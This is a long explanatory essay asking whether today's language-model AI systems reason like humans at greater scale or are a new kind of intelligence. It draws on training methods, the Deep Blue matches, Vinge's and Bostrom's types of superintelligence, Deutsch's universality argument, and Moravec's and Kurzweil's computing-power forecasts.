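# Are current AI systems a new kind of intelligence or human-like reasoning at greater scale?

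## The systems in question and the two answers

Most AI systems in use in late 2026 run on language models, which are neural networks trained to predict the next piece of text. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 are examples. These systems hold conversations, write software and carry out research projects, and much of the information they draw on comes from human writing. The engineers who build them and the scientists and philosophers who study them disagree about whether they think as humans do, only faster and in greater numbers, or are something else.

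The disagreement is older than today's models. *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2023) cites a 2022 survey of language-processing researchers on whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some nontrivial sense, given enough data and computing power. Of the 480 who replied, 51% agreed that it could and 49% disagreed. Models have become far more capable since then, but researchers still have not settled the question.

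### How a current system is made

A neural network is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, sets most of them. The network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. A separate program then adjusts the weights so that the actual next word would have received a higher probability. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, gives an example in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*. In a sentence about a professor who gave a student a lower grade than he…, the words "deserved" and "expected" should get high probabilities and "grapes" a very low one. To predict words well across a library's worth of text, a network has to learn grammar, facts and at least the statistical traces of how professors and students behave.

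Companies disclose little about the text they use. Anthropic lists public internet material, public and private datasets, and synthetic data, without further detail. The K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence has released nearly everything about its own system, in *K2-Horizon* (2026). Its largest model has about 375 billion parameters and uses 23 billion of them for each token (a word or a fragment of one). It was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and scientific literature. Much of this text was machine-written, and the team produced roughly 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text for pretraining its models. "Trained on human text" is a loose description, because a new model learns partly from software-generated text that derives only indirectly from human writing.

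A network fresh from pretraining continues a question instead of answering it. In *What Broke & Why*, a handbook on the later stages of training, Verma (2026) describes asking such a network for the capital of France and getting more quiz questions, about Germany and Italy, because quiz questions tend to come in lists. Developers correct this by training the model to imitate sample answers, and often by also training it on people's choices between rival answers.

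The next stage is reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. The model makes several attempts at a task, a program checks the result of each one, and an update makes the choices that led to successful attempts more likely. In the lecture *The Rise of Reasoning Models*, Nathan Lambert, who wrote a textbook on these methods, gives the simple example of asking a model for the sum of all primes below 20 and giving it a reward of 1 if its final answer is 77. An explanation of opportunity cost can't be checked this way, because someone has to judge its clarity and completeness. In the primes task, nobody has to show the model how to add, and it can settle on any method that produces 77, including one that no teacher would have shown it.

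The K2 Team trained five versions of its largest model this way, one each for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions while declining to answer when appropriate. It then merged the five sets of weights into a single model. The merge took a few minutes and kept most of each specialist's gains, which five human specialists cannot do.

This practice may create less new ability than the name "learning" suggests. Verma found that in small models it raised accuracy on the first attempt by about two points, but lowered the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts by about three. The training had made the model better at choosing among things it could already do. Verma used only a few processors, however, and the result may not carry over to the large companies' models. Those companies have moved a growing share of their training budgets to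 these later stages since 2024, according to Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon*.

### One problem, token by token

Sebastian Raschka, who writes textbooks on building language models, uses a word problem in the slides *From Conventional LLMs to Reasoning Models to Agents* (2026). A hiker walks 12 miles north, 5 miles east, and 12 miles south. The model has to work out how far the hiker is from the starting point.

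Software first cuts the question into tokens and replaces each one with a number. (In Raschka's simpler example, "The capital of Germany is" becomes 785, 6722, 315, 9856, 374.) The network takes the whole string of numbers and produces a score for every token in its vocabulary, about 250,000 for the larger K2-Horizon models. The software converts the scores to probabilities and draws one token, usually a likely one. For the sentence about Germany, it will nearly always draw number 19846, "Berlin". The software adds the drawn token to the end of the text and runs the network again on the longer string, repeating this until the answer is complete.

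Raschka's conventional model begins its answer to the hiker problem with "The hiker is 5 miles" and then correctly explains that the walks north and south cancel out. Because the explanation came after the "5", it couldn't have helped the model produce that number. Any cancelling before then happened in the calculations inside the network.

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it answers. In Raschka's example, the model first adds up all three walks to get 29 miles. It then writes that this is the distance travelled, which was not the question, and works out the net movement instead. The north and south walks cancel, leaving 5 miles. Each token of the draft becomes part of the input for the tokens after it, so the network can use both the false start and the correction when it produces its final answer.

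Models tend to perform better when they write more reasoning, though writing more also costs more. Raschka reproduces OpenAI's measurements on two of its open models, whose accuracy on competition mathematics and doctoral-level science questions rose as they wrote more. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* dates the resulting jump in performance to the end of 2024 and after. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, reports in the essay *An Alien Mind* (2026) that better pretraining has also made models much smarter when they write no reasoning.

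An agent is the same model with tools attached. When it writes a search query or a line of code, the surrounding software runs it and adds the result to the text, and the model generates the next token from there. This is the same loop that handled the hiker, run for much longer. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had done more than a week of genomics research with only high-level human direction. It assembled data on millions of cells from 138 animal species, then designed and trained a small model to recognise cells that play the same role in distantly related animals. That model outperformed a recent one, published in *Science*, that was a hundred times its size.

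Developers also run agents in teams. *Agentic Swarms Discover Enhanchment of Fractional Chern Insulator Gaps* (2026) compared teams of 5, 18 and 48 agents with pairs of agents working in isolation on a physics project. The larger teams did better in final results and elapsed time. They also used far more tokens, with 936 to 979 million for 48 agents against 70 to 143 million for an isolated pair. When the 48 agents had used only as many tokens as a pair, they were behind, with a score of 1.4 against 2.4 on one of the test problems.

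### Human-like, new, or not reasoning at all

All of this describes what the systems do. People disagree about what it amounts to.

On the human-like view, these systems reason as people do, and their advantages are greater speed, more copies and more knowledge. A person given the hiker problem might well add up to 29, notice the slip and start again, as the model does in its draft. But the model drafts faster than anyone can write, its owner can run as many copies as the hardware allows, and 15 trillion tokens is more than a person reading day and night would finish in a thousand lifetimes. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, gave one reason to expect the likeness in a 2023 interview that Mitchell quotes. He said that to predict what people write, a network has to learn about the world, including people's hopes and motivations. Marks, Lindsey and Olah give another version of the view,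 which Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) summarise in *Xeno-Interpretability*. On this account, pretraining teaches a network to simulate many characters, and later training selects one of them, the helpful assistant, whose beliefs and dispositions one can analyse in roughly human psychological terms.

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a commentary in *Nature* by Chen, Belkin and colleagues, makes the boldest recent claim about the level of these systems. It concludes that by reasonable standards "we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent" (quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). This supports only part of the human-like view, though people often take it as support for the whole view. A machine could reach human level by means quite unlike a human's.

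Pachocki holds that current AI systems are a new kind of intelligence, a view the title of the OpenAI essay sums up. On this view, a system is "grown more than designed". A simple optimization step, repeated an enormous number of times, produces something that works with abstract concepts and can simulate human behaviour, and that nobody fully understands. Pachocki argues that because this process differs so much from the one that made us, we cannot assume that the result shares human principles or extends them to new situations as a person would. We also cannot rank it above or below us on a single scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, also argue against a single scale, and expect AI to combine superhuman capacities in some domains with subhuman ones in others.

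People who share this view can still disagree widely. Pachocki expects machines to surpass humans at one ability after another. Mitchell emphasizes their odd failures and their lack of a body, curiosity, or any stake in the consequences. In WBUR's radio programme *Is AI actually thinking?*, Mitchell said that people also predict each other's words, but that much else goes on in the human mind. Sutskever is hard to place because he had credited networks with learning about human hopes, but said in 2025 that they generalize "dramatically worse than people".

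According to the pattern view, there is no reasoning to classify. On this view, the models reproduce regularities in their training text, and their fluent language tempts us to see a mind behind it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, cites work arguing that chains of thought rely on statistical pattern matching instead of genuine abstraction. It also cites the cognitive scientists van Rooij and Guest, who call current systems "decoys" when researchers take them as models of human cognition. Subbarao Kambhampati's term for the proposed mechanism is approximate retrieval, which Mitchell explains in the talk *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. A system can answer a question it has not encountered before by interpolating from similar questions that it has.

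The hiker problem shows how hard it is to rule out pattern matching. Puzzles about walking north, east and south are common, so a correct "5" is weak evidence of reasoning. A crude pattern matcher might give 13, since 5, 12 and 13 are the sides of a textbook right triangle. Pattern matching can also score well on tests. Mitchell and Krakauer describe BERT, an earlier language model that came close to human scores at judging which of two statements fitted an argument. It had relied on cues such as the word "not", and when researchers rewrote the items to remove those cues, its score fell to about chance. BERT was tiny by present standards, so its case shows that a model can score well this way but leaves open whether current models do.

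The new-kind view and the pattern view both reject the likeness to human thought, but they make different predictions. If the models only reproduce patterns, they should break down as problems become less like their training text. Recent AI proofs of open problems in mathematics are some evidence against this. If the models reason by unfamiliar means, they should sometimes succeed on new problems and sometimes fail where no person would. An intermediate possibility is that they have a strange kind of mind that does not reason. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) propose in *How LLMs Might Think* that if language models think at all, they probably do so purely by association, without rationality.

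The answer affects how far to trust these systems and how closely to supervise them, as Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) points out. It also matters to forecasters, many of whom write about a singularity, a period of technological change so fast or so strange that ordinary forecasting fails. Some singularity scenarios require only many fast, human-like workers. These include the one Pachocki worries about, in which a few people with a large computer could soon do what once took thousands of experts, and some versions of the intelligence explosion, in which each generation of machines designs a more capable one. Other scenarios require minds that can do what no number of people could do in any amount of time, and evidence that today's systems resemble fast humans would not make those more likely. If the pattern view is right, language models alone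 would probably bring about neither kind of scenario, since both depend on research that nobody has yet written down.

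## What "different in kind" and "human-like" can mean

People who call AI systems human-like and people who call them new are often comparing different things. Chen, Belkin and colleagues judge the systems by what they can do, and hold that some are already generally intelligent. Pachocki bases his argument for a new kind of intelligence on the process that produced them. Kambhampati claims that they arrive at their answers by "approximate retrieval", which could be true even if the other two views are also right.

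People mix up four comparisons between AI systems and humans: results, method, origin and reach. A system may match people, differ from them in degree, or differ in kind on any of these. A difference in kind is one that more speed, copies, memory or data would not remove.

### Results, method, origin and reach

Results are the tasks a system completes and how well it completes them. A pocket calculator does long division better than any person but can't write a letter. A single overall score hides such uneven abilities. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Vincent Conitzer warn in *What do Large Language Models tell us about ourselves?* that a machine can match people on a whole task while being much better at some parts of it and much worse at others.

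What impresses people also changes. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec recalls that people called early computers "giant brains" because they calculated like thousands of mathematicians. He thinks the awe wore off partly because the same machines were so stupid at everything else.

Method is the way a system gets its results. In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr set out three levels at which one can describe it. The computational level describes what the system computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The algorithmic level describes how the system represents information and the steps it takes. The implementation level describes the physical parts that carry out those steps. Marr's example was a cash register. At the computational level it adds, and addition is the right operation because the order of the goods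 should not change the total.

A calculator and a child who both add 27 and 15 are doing the same thing at the computational level. Their steps are also similar, since most pocket calculators store each decimal digit separately and add column by column, carrying the one. Only the parts differ, because the calculator uses transistors and the child uses neurons. For the sine of 40 degrees, the steps differ too. Many calculators compute it through a long series of shifts and additions that isn't taught in schools, while a student in the 1950s looked it up in a printed table.

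Marr also remarked that nobody could understand how birds fly by studying only feathers. It also takes aerodynamics, which applies equally to aeroplanes. Both stay up by pushing air downwards, but a bird's flapping wings provide lift and thrust together, while an aeroplane gets lift from fixed wings and thrust from an engine. So whether an aeroplane flies "the way a bird does" depends on the level of analysis. With AI, nobody disputes that chips are unlike brain tissue, and the argument is mostly about the algorithmic level.

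Origin is the process that shaped the system. Natural selection shaped the bird, and engineers, some of whom studied birds, designed the aeroplane. Different origins can lead to the same method. Octopuses and people evolved their eyes separately, but both focus an image through a lens. This matters for the arguments of Pachocki and Andrej Karpathy, a cofounder of OpenAI, who both emphasize how the models came about. An unfamiliar origin is a reason to expect unfamiliar methods, but someone still has to check which methods the system uses.

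Reach is the set of intellectual tasks a mind can do, given as much time as it needs. Flight offers a rough parallel. An aeroplane's advantage over a bird is mostly speed and load, but a rocket can get to the Moon, which birds and aeroplanes can never do, however long they fly, because they need air.

A simple calculator is superhuman at arithmetic, though it adds in a fairly ordinary way. It is artificial in origin and can do far fewer kinds of tasks than a child. Its advantage at arithmetic is only a difference of degree, because a person with paper and enough time gets the same answers. But its inability to plan an afternoon is a difference in kind, because making it faster would not help.

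### Deep Blue from both sides of the board

In February 1996 Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, began a six-game match against Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. In the first game the machine pushed a pawn where Kasparov could easily take it. In his essay *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, Kasparov called this "a wonderful and extremely human move", because the sacrifice damaged his position in ways that mattered only much later. Computers were expected to count material and miss such long-term effects. Kasparov also wrote that he could smell "a new kind of intelligence across the table". In his account of this match and the rematch, Moravec gives the phrase as "alien intelligence".

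Kasparov, then world champion, thus saw the same move as both very human and new. He later learned that Deep Blue had calculated every line as far as the recovery of the pawn, six moves later, so in its calculations the move was not a sacrifice. He then asked whether a move is intelligent if a computer makes it "for completely different reasons" from a person's. In terms of the four comparisons, the move was human-like in its result but not in its method.

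*Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) describes a chess machine that tried each legal move, each reply to it, and so on. It scored the position at the end of each line, then worked backwards, assuming each side would choose its own best move. In three minutes it could cover every line to a depth of about twelve half-moves, and it followed lines of forced moves further. The 1997 version had 480 special-purpose chips and averaged 126 million positions a second in its longer searches.

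Kasparov won the 1996 match 4–2, largely by finding this method's weaknesses. In one game he slightly changed the order of moves in a well-known opening. This wouldn't have bothered a human opponent, but Deep Blue had nothing useful in its database for the position, so it began calculating from scratch and found no good plan.

Deep Blue won the May 1997 rematch against Kasparov 3.5–2.5. In *IBM Owes Mankind a Rematch*, Kasparov singled out the second game, in which Deep Blue passed up a decisive short-term gain and showed "a very human sense of danger". He resigned that game in a position from which he might have escaped, because he trusted the computer not to have overlooked the escape. It had overlooked it, so his wrong idea of how the computer played lost him half a point.

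Deep Blue's builders saw no mind in its play. Moravec reports that they attributed it to a large store of openings and endings, scoring tuned with grandmasters' help, and above all raw speed. IBM's website even gave the answer "no" to the question of whether Deep Blue used artificial intelligence at all. Korf (1997), in *Does Deep-Blue use AI?*, objected that IBM was treating AI as the simulation of human thought. He argued that the field had always included techniques no person could use, and that game search was one of the oldest. IBM's history page *Deep Blue* now quotes Kasparov as saying he had seen "something similar to an artificial intellect".

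Deep Blue's machinery did more than search fast. The scoring function in the 1997 chips recognised more than 8,000 features of a position, including king safety, pawn structure and trapped pieces, up from about 6,400 the year before. Campbell and colleagues had decided after the first match that the search was good enough, and they spent most of the time before the second improving the scoring. Some of the new features addressed weaknesses that Kasparov and the grandmaster Joel Benjamin had exposed. Much of the chess knowledge in Deep Blue was thus human knowledge, entered by hand. Strong human players also search, looking ahead along a few promising lines, which is why Bengio and Conitzer suggest that the difference from Deep Blue's search may be one of degree.

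Moravec sided with Kasparov. He argued that engineers, who see the mechanism from inside, will be the last to admit that a machine has a mind, and that a brain under a microscope doesn't look intelligent either. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks a mechanical description rules out intelligence. But as the machine's opponent, Kasparov could not tell long-range judgement from very long calculation, and in 1996 he had guessed wrong.

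Deep Blue had almost no reach. With unlimited time, its search could follow every possible game to the end and play perfect chess, but it still couldn't do anything else. Murray Campbell, one of its builders, makes this point in Live Science's *What Is Intelligence?*. He also concludes from the match that there is "more than one way to look at a complex problem": the human way, which uses experience and intuition, and a more computer-like way.

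### Faster minds and better minds

Deep Blue surpassed people only at chess, but the worry about future systems is that they might surpass people generally. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge distinguished two ways this could happen. Weak superhumanity is a human-equivalent mind that runs much faster, while strong superhumanity surpasses people in more than speed.

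Weak superhumanity would already be formidable, even though it requires no thought that an ordinary person couldn't have. Vinge asks the reader to imagine being locked at home by captors who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner would have about a year to plan for every half-minute the captors experience, and Vinge has little doubt that the prisoner would find a way out.

Vinge uses the example of a dog to show that minds can differ in more than speed. He imagines speeding up a dog's mind enormously. At a million times normal speed, it would live through a thousand years in under nine hours. He asks whether those thousand years of "doggy living" would produce a single human insight. Presumably they would not, because the dog would only have more time to repeat the thoughts it can already have, which don't include geometry.

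So some minds can't reach ideas that others can, however long they think. It doesn't follow that a similar gap separates us from some higher mind. Vinge argues for one by analogy, and concedes that it is hard to say precisely what a strongly superhuman mind would be like. The dog argument is consistent with two possibilities. Minds may form a long series of levels, with dogs and people on two of the lower ones. Or there may be a single threshold, which a species crosses when it can put any idea into symbols and work on it, and which people have already crossed.

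The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes three forms of superintelligence, where Vinge has two. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, summarises them. A speed superintelligence does what a person does, only faster. A collective superintelligence combines many smaller minds and improves with more minds or better organisation. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people cannot do in practice, and it need not be faster than people at the tasks they can do. Bostrom explains this last form by comparing people with other animals, and people who have a particular mental capacity with people who lack it.

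The guide illustrates the ways of being better with a baker, who can bake a cake faster, bake more cakes, or bake better cakes. For many jobs, one kind of improvement is a poor substitute for another. Someone who worked at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten ordinary people searching at once would save much less time. Nobody knows what it would mean to multiply quality by ten.

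Large groups also waste effort. In the discussion under the guide, one participant claimed that significant advances per scientist had fallen by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, and blamed a scientific community too large to notice its own discoveries. A physicist who worked on graphene, a one-atom-thick sheet of carbon, said instead that the early experiments had been simple, but each could be published only once, and every later one was harder. Better organisation might prevent a million copies of an AI researcher from wasting effort, but it would not make the remaining problems easier. Nobody in the discussion had data that could decide between the two explanations.

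Bostrom says that the three forms differ in direct reach, the kinds of task each is especially good at. Their indirect reach is the same, because any of them could eventually build the others. A team of fast human-like engineers might design a mind of higher quality and then have it do what they could not. This is one route into an intelligence explosion. Because weak superhumanity could produce the strong kind, the line between them is less reassuring than it looks. But the equality holds only for minds capable of engineering, which excludes the fast dog.

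### The universality objection

Some people deny that there could be a separate "quality" of mind above the human one. Their argument comes from the theory of computation:

1. Any computation breaks down into steps that need no insight, such as reading a symbol, looking up a rule and writing another symbol. The mathematician Alan Turing reached this definition in 1936 by considering what a human clerk does with pencil and squared paper.
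2. A single machine can carry out every computation if it receives the rules along with the problem. Turing proved that such a universal machine exists. A person who can follow written rules can do whatever it does.
3. An AI system is a program running on a computer, so everything it produces is the result of a computation.
4. A person with the rules, enough paper and enough time could therefore produce any output that any AI system produces.
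5. All that separates the person from the system is speed and memory, so a quality superintelligence is really a speed superintelligence with a bigger notebook.

Almost nobody disputes the first two steps. The third is true of today's systems by construction (the clerk can throw dice where the software draws a token at random), but extending it to every possible mind requires the further assumption that all of physics is computable. The disagreement begins with the move from the fourth step to the fifth.

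David Deutsch, a physicist who helped found quantum computing, defends a stronger conclusion in Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *David Deutsch*. He argues that people are "universal explainers", able in principle to grasp any explanation that any other being can grasp. He reasons that the brain can run any program, so only speed and memory limit it, and people can extend both with the same technology that would give a machine its advantage.

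The astronomer Martin Rees suggests that, just as apes cannot comprehend quantum mechanics, extraterrestrials may comprehend something we never could because their brains have special parts for it. Deutsch replies that such a part would still be a computer, exchanging electrical and chemical signals with the rest of the brain. If we built an artificial device that sent the same signals and attached it to a person, he argues, that person would have the missing capacity.

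Patel pressed Deutsch on people who seem unable to learn such things now. In one American survey, more than a fifth of adults scored at a level where they could not find the expiry date on a driving licence. Asked whether they could learn quantum computing, Deutsch said yes, barring brain damage. He compared them to an acquaintance who will never speak Mandarin because he will never want to enough, though nothing in his brain prevents it. Patel then pointed to identical twins raised apart, whose IQ scores are about as close as one person's scores on two different days. Deutsch answered that some unmeasured feature of how people treat such children might explain the similarity. His is the weaker explanation of the test scores, but those scores show only what people manage in an hour or so. His claim is about what they could manage with no time limit, which no twin study measures.

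Deutsch limits the claim to people and artificial general intelligence, by which he means a program that can create explanations as people do. He does not extend it to animals. A wolf in a strange forest, he says, is running a very sophisticated program supplied by its genes and creates no explanations. He would presumably agree with Vinge about the dog. His argument leaves open whether today's language models can create explanations as people do or are more like the wolf. If Deutsch is right, a machine may equal human reach or fall short of it, but cannot exceed it.

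### Time, paper and understanding

The simplest reply is that nobody has enough time. K2-Horizon's largest model uses about 23 billion parameters for each token, and each parameter requires about one multiplication and one addition. A clerk doing one operation a second without sleeping would need nearly 1,500 years to produce a single token. A real person would probably take longer, because Moravec puts a person's general-purpose calculating ability at less than one computer instruction a second. Even at the clerk's speed, writing "The hiker is 5 miles", the opening of the answer in Raschka's word problem, would take more than 7,000 years. Deutsch accepts limits of this sort, and mentions route-planning problems that nobody could solve within the age of the universe. He regards them as limits on speed that don't affect reach.

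He is right by the definition of a difference in kind, but that definition misses most of what people mean by a better mind because it ignores how long a task takes. With unlimited time, almost any person or computer could solve the same problems. A home computer from 1980 could run any existing program if it had enough extra storage. A patient clerk could find a proof of any provable theorem by listing all possible strings of symbols in order of length and checking each one. By this definition, the clerk does not differ in kind from the greatest mathematician.

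*David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, raises a related point about memory. Turing's universal machine has an endless supply of paper, while brains are finite, and nobody can erase a brain and load new contents into it. On this view, a limit on how much a mind can hold at once also limits which theories it can entertain, so a large enough difference in memory is a difference in kind. Deutsch would reply that a person can use a computer to make up for limited memory. In his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, he says that people have used pencil and paper to help them understand the world for centuries, and quotes Einstein's remark that "My pencil and I are more clever than I."

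The forum's better objection is that carrying out steps is different from understanding them. One contributor gives the example of the Ackermann function, whose rule fits on three lines but whose values grow so fast that the one for the inputs 4 and 2 has 19,729 digits. Someone with an endless notebook could work out a much larger value and learn nothing beyond its digits. The philosopher John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment illustrates the same distinction. A person who knows no Chinese uses a rulebook to answer questions in Chinese so well that people outside think they are talking with a Chinese speaker. The person still doesn't understand Chinese, though perhaps the room as a whole does, as some of Searle's critics say.

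This means the clerk could produce an AI system's outputs without having its abilities. After 7,000 years of multiplying, the clerk would have a correct sentence about a hiker but might have no idea what the work was for. The clerk also started with written rules that somebody had to find, and the objection doesn't show that a person could find or follow the ideas behind every possible set of rules.

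Deutsch's answer is the artificial brain part, which would become part of the person's own thinking, unlike a rulebook on the desk. Another contributor to the forum partly accepts this. If engineers slowly added hardware to a brain until its owner no longer thought of it as a tool, that future person might come to understand anything, yet still be unable to explain it to the person of today. The contributor compares this to explaining what group theory has to do with semiconductors to oneself at five, who could manage every symbol without understanding the purpose.

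That comparison can also support Deutsch, because children grow up and some learn group theory without gaining new brain parts. Rees needs an example of something that no amount of growing up would let us understand. Nobody has produced one, and it would be hard to recognise because it would look to us much like an unsolved problem. The universality argument establishes that humans and machines have equal reach in the outputs they can produce, but it gives only a reason to suspect that they have equal reach in what they can understand.

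### More than one way to understand

Mitchell and Krakauer propose that there may be several kinds of understanding, whereas the dispute so far assumes a single kind that a mind has more or less of. They describe human understanding as building compact models with clear causes from little data, as when astronomy moved from Ptolemy's circles upon circles to Kepler's ellipses and then to Newton's gravity. A large neural network draws on enormous numbers of statistical correlations. People usually call such correlations shortcuts, but Mitchell and Krakauer ask whether the word still fits if the correlations predict better than any theory. Their examples are Google DeepMind's AlphaZero, which plays chess, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

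In their view, these could be new kinds of understanding among many, each suited to different problems. The networks would do better on tasks that depend on huge amounts of recorded knowledge, and people would do better on tasks with little data and strong causal structure. They wrote this in early 2023, before reasoning models. Mathematics has since become an obvious place to test this idea, because a proof needs hardly any data and a lot of structure.

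The proposal is mainly about method, so someone can accept the zoo and still agree with Deutsch about reach. It would bear on reach only if one kind of understanding led to things that the other could never arrive at. Mitchell and Krakauer raise that possibility when they ask whether the correlations might support forms of logic that people cannot access.

Superhuman performance does not by itself show that a system is different in kind. Bengio and Conitzer write that if a system clearly exceeds what any human can do, it must at some level be doing "something truly new", but a footnote makes a possible exception for a machine that does exactly what we do, only faster. That exception covers a calculator doing addition and all of weak superhumanity. It should probably also cover advantages that come from running many copies or having more memory, since a thousand competent clerks can do more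 than any one person without any of them doing something new.

One way to test whether a superhuman result reflects more than speed is to give humans more time and see whether the gap closes. Chess came close to such a test when Mike Valvo beat Deep Thought, a predecessor of Deep Blue that examined about 700,000 positions a second, in a correspondence match, where players may take days over a move. Campbell and colleagues thought it was clear that Valvo had searched significantly deeper than their machine. Deep Blue was more than a hundred times faster than Deep Thought, and Kasparov did not have days to think about each move when he played it in 1997, so that match did not show whether more time would have closed the gap.

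## Moravec's and Kurzweil's forecasts from computing power

Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil both forecast human-level machines by estimating how much computation a brain does and when a computer that powerful would be cheap. Moravec, who spent his career building robots that navigate by sight, predicted in 1998 that the hardware would arrive in the 2020s. Kurzweil invented reading machines and speech recognisers, popularised the idea of the singularity, and later joined Google. He has said since 1999 that machines will reach human level by 2029. Enough time has passed to check both their arithmetic and their assumptions about minds.

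### From a patch of retina to a brain

The retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, picks out edges and movement. Robot vision programs do the same job, so the retina offers a rough rate of exchange between nerve tissue and computing. Moravec used it in 1998 as follows:

1. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, each reporting on edges or movement in one small patch of the image.
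2. A vision program needs about 100 computer instructions for one such detection, so a million detections take 100 million instructions.
3. The retina repeats this about ten times a second. Matching it takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second).
4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Matching it should therefore take 100 million MIPS, which is 10¹⁴ (a hundred trillion) instructions a second.

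Scaling from the retina to the whole brain is the weakest step, because it assumes that retinal tissue is typical of the brain. The result also depends on whether one scales by volume or by number of neurons. Moravec gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of only 1,000, so scaling by neurons would have given 10¹². He preferred volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina.

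Moravec's estimate allows each neuron about 1,000 instructions per second, which he admits is probably too few to simulate a real one. He had in mind efficient programs that do the work of groups of about a thousand neurons. His figure is therefore the computing power needed to match what the brain does, using any method a good programmer or a learning program can find.

Moravec checked the result against chess. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer, which used about 16,000 instructions per position, would have needed about 3 million MIPS to match that speed, a thirtieth of the estimate for a brain. Moravec thought Kasparov could plausibly apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, which would explain why the two were evenly matched. But nobody had measured that efficiency, and a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.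 The computing needed for a skill also depends heavily on the program, and programs improve. In 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone, won a tournament at grandmaster strength while examining fewer than 20,000 positions a second, less than a ten-thousandth of Deep Blue's rate.

The estimate had grown over the years. Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that he began in the early 1970s by counting switching operations in the brain and got 10¹² a second, which he wrote up in 1974. Computers in AI laboratories did about a million, so people thought the number absurdly pessimistic. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought existing computers were fast enough and the field needed only some theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec's first calculation from the retina, in the mid-1980s, gave 10¹³, and switching from neuron count to volume in the 1990s gave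 10¹⁴.

Moravec's early forecasts did not come true. In 1974 he thought a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could assemble the computing power in about ten years, but nobody paid for one. His later dates hardly moved, even though his estimate of the computing power needed rose tenfold, because computers had been getting cheaper faster than he had assumed. In the 1980s he expected a $10,000 machine to match the brain's computing power by 2020 or 2030, and by 2004 he expected a $1,000 machine to do so by about 2030.

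The largest machines of 1998 were within a factor of a hundred of Moravec's estimate, but he didn't expect anyone to use a supercomputer to imitate one human. He asked why anyone would tie up a rare twenty-million-dollar asset that way when millions of inexpensive humans were available. He thought human-like machines would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000.

Moravec also thought money explained why AI had disappointed people for so long. *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998) describes researchers moving from $10 million machines in the 1960s to $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s. Because budgets fell as fast as computing prices, a typical AI program had about 1 MIPS throughout, roughly equivalent to an insect on his scale. When the available power began to rise after 1990, computers started to read text and recognise speech.

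### The rising flood

Moravec pictures human abilities as a landscape and growing computer power as water rising over it. The lowlands are arithmetic and rote memory, the foothills are chess and theorem proving, and the peaks are locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction. By 1998 the water had reached the foothills, and he expected it to cover the peaks within another half-century.

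Moravec's paradox is that skills people find effortless, such as crossing a room, are often the hardest to give a machine, while skills people find hard, such as proving a theorem, can be easy for it. Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, attributes this to evolution. Our ancestors had hundreds of millions of years of selection for seeing, moving and escaping danger, but almost none for long division. A person doing sums by hand uses tens of billions of neurons to process about one digit a second. If the same brain could be rewired into 10 billion arithmetic circuits, each doing 100 calculations a second, it would calculate a million times faster than an early computer. Early computers looked like giant brains only because people calculate so badly. When researchers attached cameras to them, the computers needed hours to find and grasp a few wooden blocks.

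On this account, a peak's height reflects how much efficient neural machinery evolution has devoted to a skill, and therefore how much computing power a machine needs to match that skill.

Moravec expected robots to gain abilities in the same order as animals had. Perhaps by 2010, robots with a lizard's 5,000 MIPS would do almost any simple chore that someone had programmed. A second generation, with a mouse's 100,000 MIPS, would learn from reward and punishment. A robot with a monkey's 5 million MIPS could rehearse actions in a simulation of its surroundings before trying them. General abstract reasoning would come last, at 100 million MIPS. Programs had reasoned in narrow fields since the 1950s, but Moravec thought their symbols meant nothing until a person interpreted them. A medical program, for example, needed a doctor to type in the symptoms and carry out the treatment. He thought a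 robot's model of the physical world would give the symbols meaning.

### The law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) treats falling computer prices as one case of a general pattern. He argues that any evolutionary process speeds up because it uses the products of one stage to make the next. Engineers, for example, design new computers on existing computers. Success also attracts money, which speeds the process further. He plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century and found that it doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, then every two years, and every year by 2001.

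Computing technology moved from electromechanical calculators through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits. Each technology followed an S-shaped curve, growing slowly, then quickly, then levelling off. Kurzweil claims that a new technology takes over each time one levels off, so the overall curve keeps rising. He expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

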